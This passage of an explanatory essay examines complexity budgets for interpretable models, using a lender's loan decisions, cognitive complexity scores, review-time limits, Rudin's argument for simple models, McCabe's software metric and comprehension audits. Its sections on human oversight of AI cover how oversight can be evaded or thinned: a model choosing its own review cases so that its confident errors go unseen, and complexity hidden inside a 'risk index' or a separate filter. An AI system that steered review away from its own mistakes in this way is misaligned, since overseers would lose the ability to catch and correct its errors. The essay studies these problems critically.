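A model with only five inputs can still be complex. Five yes-or-no inputs can combine in 32 ways, which allows about 4.3 billion decision rules. In many of these rules, the effect of each input depends on all the others. The points score is easy to understand because it only adds. Other common limits also allow complex models.

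| Limit | What it keeps small | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Five inputs | The facts that an officer must check | How the inputs interact |
| Five if-then rules | The number of lines to read | The number of conditions in each line |
| A decision tree four questions deep | The questions asked about one applicant | The whole tree, which can have 15 questions and 16 endings |

Which models count as simple also depends on the type of limit. A decision tree would need five levels to reproduce the points score exactly, so a limit of four levels would rule the score out, although most people would find it easier than a four-level tree with 15 questions. Doshi-Velez and Kim raised this difficulty in 2017 when they asked how to compare a model that uses few features with one that relies on a few typical examples. They thought such measures were appropriate substitutes for human understanding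 once experiments on people had validated them. A limit on tree depth may suit an officer who has to follow one applicant through the tree, but an auditor who has to read the whole tree needs a limit on the number of questions.

### The cognitive complexity score

Lalor and Guo tried to put every kind of algorithm on one scale. Their method breaks an algorithm into steps that the reader already knows, such as adding or taking an average, and gives each step n a load:

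CL(n) = C(n) + P(n) + 1.

C(n) is the number of conditions the reader must keep in mind during the step, P(n) is the number of earlier steps that feed directly into it, and the 1 is for the step itself. The algorithm's score is the sum of e^CL(n) over the steps, where e is about 2.718, so each extra item in a step nearly triples that step's contribution to the score.

Their simplest example is a shop's revenue, calculated by multiplying each product's price by the quantity sold and adding up the results. Multiplying has a load of 1 and adding has a load of 2, so the score is e + e², or about 10. Counting only products that cost more than $10 raises the score to 27, and counting only those that also sold more than 100 units raises it to 75. For a reader who has learned to multiply two lists and add up the results in a single operation, the three scores are 2.7, 7.4 and 20.

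Four steps, each with a load of 2, have a total complexity of about 30, while a single step with a load of 5 has a complexity of about 148. Evidence on human limits gives some support to this pattern, since Halford's academics could only guess when five variables interacted, while Lage's participants coped with five concepts by taking them one at a time.

However, it doesn't support the rate of growth. Lalor and Guo assume an exponential because load grows faster than the number of items, and they accept that another curve could replace it. They did not test the score on people. Their "load" also counts conditions and earlier steps, which are not quite the variables that Halford's team counted.

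If people can only guess at a load of 5, 148 may be too low a score for such a step. A budget of 200 would allow one step with a load of 5 but forbid 28 steps with a load of 2, which total 207. An officer could probably work through the 28 easy steps but would fail at the hard one. It would be safer to limit the load of any single step and the number of steps separately.

The score has a bigger gap for machine learning, because it measures how hard a procedure is to learn, not how hard its results are to explain. Repeating an operation over a whole list doesn't raise the score, so adding up 1,000 products scores the same as adding up three. That is sensible for revenue, where every product gets the same treatment for the same obvious reason. But a neural network also repeats a few simple operations, using different parameters each time, so a huge network might get a low score. Someone could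 learn its procedure in an afternoon and still have no idea why the parameters led to a refusal.

### A budget of minutes

Time is easier to measure. At twelve minutes a case, an officer can review 40 cases in a 480-minute day. If the lender's systems make 4,000 decisions a day, the officer can review 1% of them. Reviewing them all would take 100 officers, and a single officer would have only 7.2 seconds for each.

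The budget is useful only if the lender decides what happens to the other 3,960. Otherwise the officer will decide, probably by reading faster. Developers who supervise AI agents already skim and take other shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes these habits as necessary adaptations to an impossible workload rather than laziness, and calls for a debate about which are acceptable. A lender could have that debate before the files arrive. It could hire more officers, hold back decisions that nobody has reviewed, or admit that people review only 1% of them.

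Naito (2026) goes further in *The Supervision Paradox*, claiming that as AI becomes more capable, people will have to use it less wherever errors have very serious consequences. The paper, which has not been peer reviewed, bases this claim on the limits of human cognition. The conclusion would follow if a person had to approve every output, but it is less clear that it follows where random sampling or formal proofs can replace some of that review.

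Another approach is to draw the 40 cases from those most likely to be wrong. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of allocating scarce attention, and calls for clear criteria for when an agent must stop and ask a person. Suppose 80 of the 4,000 decisions are wrong. Forty reviews chosen at random will include 0.8 wrong decisions on average. If the lender can identify 400 doubtful cases that contain half the errors, 40 reviews chosen at random from those will include four on average.

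The other 40 errors then get no review. If the model used its own confidence to choose the doubtful cases, these will be the mistakes it made confidently, which AI judges also tend to repeat. The lender should therefore keep some of the 40 review places, perhaps ten, for randomly chosen cases.

### What a simple model costs

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case for limiting the model itself. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that explanations of opaque models are often unfaithful, and that lenders and courts should use models that people can read. She also argued that such models usually lose little accuracy when the data come as a table of meaningful columns. In one of her examples, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a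 commercial tool that American courts have used for that purpose.

Rudin argues that simple models should often fit the data about as well as complicated ones. A limited dataset rarely determines a single best model, and many quite different models may fit it almost equally well. The more of these there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. This is a good reason to look for a simple model before adopting a complicated one, though the search may fail.

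More recent comparisons mostly support her view about tabular data. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel and colleagues compared seven types of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. An additive model draws a curve for each input and adds up the results. HingeEBM, the readable model that a coding agent designed, also works this way. But an additive model with 30 inputs has 30 curves, many more parts than a five-item score, so these results are better evidence for a generous complexity budget than for a tight one.

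Whether a loss in performance counts as small can depend on who describes it. Lalor and Guo compared two ways of predicting how people will rate films. The simpler method starts from the average rating and adjusts it for the film and the viewer, while the other looks for viewers with similar tastes. Their complexity scores were 172 and 360 for someone with high school mathematics, and the second score fell to 259 for someone with more training. Lalor and Guo call the two methods' predictions similar and suggest that managers might prefer the simpler one. But the simpler method's typical error was about 10% larger, and the complex method scored 27% higher on a measure of how well each ranked the films. Differences of this size may not matter for films, but a lender would want to know about them.

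No one has built a simple model for some tasks, such as drafting a letter or describing a photograph, so limiting the model's complexity would amount to banning AI from them. Even in the bird-identification test, the model that used only named concepts was far less accurate than the one that also had unnamed units. Where a large model is worth having, the budget has to apply to its output or to the review. For example, a software company could let its AI tools write code but reject any change too long for a colleague to read in half an hour.

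In the lender's case, the five-input model makes ten more mistakes per 1,000 decisions than the 200-input model, or 40 more a day. The officer reviews only 40 files a day, so he could make up the difference only if every file contained a mistake and he caught them all. Easier review by one officer cannot justify the simpler model. Review by the applicants might justify it, because each of them can check her own score sheet and will know at once if a default is not hers. Whether their corrections would make up for the 40 extra mistakes a day depends on how many mistakes come from wrong facts that an applicant would recognise. The lender could find out by sending score sheets to a few hundred refused applicants and counting the corrections.

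### Moving the complexity elsewhere

A lender could meet a five-item limit without making anything simpler. It might replace "no default in the last three years" with "low risk index", where the index comes from a neural network with 200 inputs. The score sheet would still have five lines, and the officer could still add them up.

American law already permits something similar. The U.S. Code does not require a credit agency to explain a score that another company developed, only to pass on that company's name and contact details. The limit of four factors also does not apply to mortgage scores that account for things like deposit size, because the statute excludes them from its definition of a credit score.

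The lender could also move the complexity into a separate component. The points score might decide every application that reaches it, while an opaque "fraud filter" removes a fifth of applicants beforehand. Or the lender could change its description of the reader. Lalor and Guo's method counts an operation as one step if the reader already knows it, so a lender could lower its measured complexity by declaring that its officers know "debt burden". This is legitimate if they do, as an experienced officer might, but somebody would have to test them.

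Counting everything between the applicant's raw records and the decision would put any model over budget, because even "income" depends on rules about bonuses, overtime and tax. A more workable rule would count an item as one only if a person can check it without relying on the model. The officer can compare "at least two years in the same job" with a letter from the employer. The officer can't check "low risk index" against anything outside the network, so the lender would have to count all 200 inputs behind it. An inspector should also follow a few applications from start to finish to find any filter the lender left out of the count.

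### Limits on functions in software

In 1976, Thomas McCabe proposed measuring the complexity of a function, a self-contained piece of a program, by the number of independent paths through it. For ordinary code, this is the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one, so a function with nine "if" statements scores 10. McCabe suggested 10 as a reasonable maximum. NASA now sets a complexity budget for safety-critical components, with a limit of 15 and a requirement that someone review and justify any exception.

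It is less certain that such limits reduce faults. Functions with high scores tend to contain more faults, but they also tend to be longer, and longer functions have more places for faults. In a 2000 study of a large telephone-switching system, Norman Fenton and Niclas Ohlsson found that McCabe's measure predicted faults no better than the number of lines did. Such studies also compare functions that happened to differ in complexity, so they do not show what happens when a manager imposes a limit. There seems to be little good evidence on that.

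Programmers can also evade the limit. A function with 18 decisions scores 19, but splitting it into two functions with nine decisions each gives both a score of 10. This helps if a reader can understand each half separately. If the halves constantly depend on each other, the reader must follow the same 18 decisions across two places. Still, a program can calculate the score with little effort, and a high score is a sensible reason to inspect the code. A lender could likewise use a limit to decide which of its models to inspect, without treating a pass as proof that anyone understands the model.

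### An examination instead of a number

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for companies that use AI to do AI research. Independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the team responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. Each important aspect must be clear to at least one member of the team. If the team fails, it stops developing that work, and any release that depends on it, until it has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the company suspends the team's authority to release anything and withdraws the affected releases.

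This prevents some of the evasion. Auditors define a piece of work by its purpose and effect, so a team cannot avoid the audit by splitting the work into hundreds of small changes. The number of inputs or lines of code also doesn't matter if the team can explain them. But the auditors' grades depend on judgement, and nobody has yet shown that the audits improve safety. Bodkin and colleagues expect the audits to make researchers more careful, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

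The audits require teams to thoroughly understand a system's design and how their code behaves, but not to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour any better than the industry can. The lender's developers could therefore pass by describing their data, code and tests, without knowing why the model refused the loan applicant.

To cover that, the lender would have to examine its officers too. An auditor could take a refusal that an officer confirmed last week, remove the explanation model's paragraph, and ask the officer which facts decided the case and what would have changed the result. An officer using the points score could answer from the sheet, but one using the 200-input model might remember only a green tick.
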